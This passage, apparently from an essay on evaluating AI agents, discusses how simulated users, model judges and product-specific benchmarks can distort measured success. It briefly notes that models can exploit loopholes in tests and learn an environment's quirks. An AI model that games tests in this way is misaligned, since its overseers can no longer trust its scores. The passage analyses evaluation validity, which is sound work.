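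The choice of simulated user can matter as much as the choice of agent. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one Claude model with another as the simulated customer changed the same agent's success rate by almost 9 points. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that simulators whose messages more closely resembled real users' messages did not always agree better with people's ratings of the assistants. Zhou and colleagues found that language models often rate conversations more favourably than people do, and concluded that success with a simulated user shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

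A model that trains in an environment can also learn its quirks, which raises G for that model alone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly points out that loopholes in tests penalise models that stick to what the tester intended. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 outscored Composer 2.5 on several independent benchmarks, but Composer 2.5 beat them on CursorBench when every model ran at its default settings. Cursor trained Composer for its own product, so benchmark scores can't show whether it has a real advantage there or is just familiar with the kind of task that Cursor tests.

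For a direct test, a developer could give each of several checkpoints from one training run to a random group of users, then compare the gains in simulation with the gains in use. With the figures above, five checkpoints and a control group would need about 880,000 sessions. Cursor probably has enough users to do this, but it hasn't published such a comparison.
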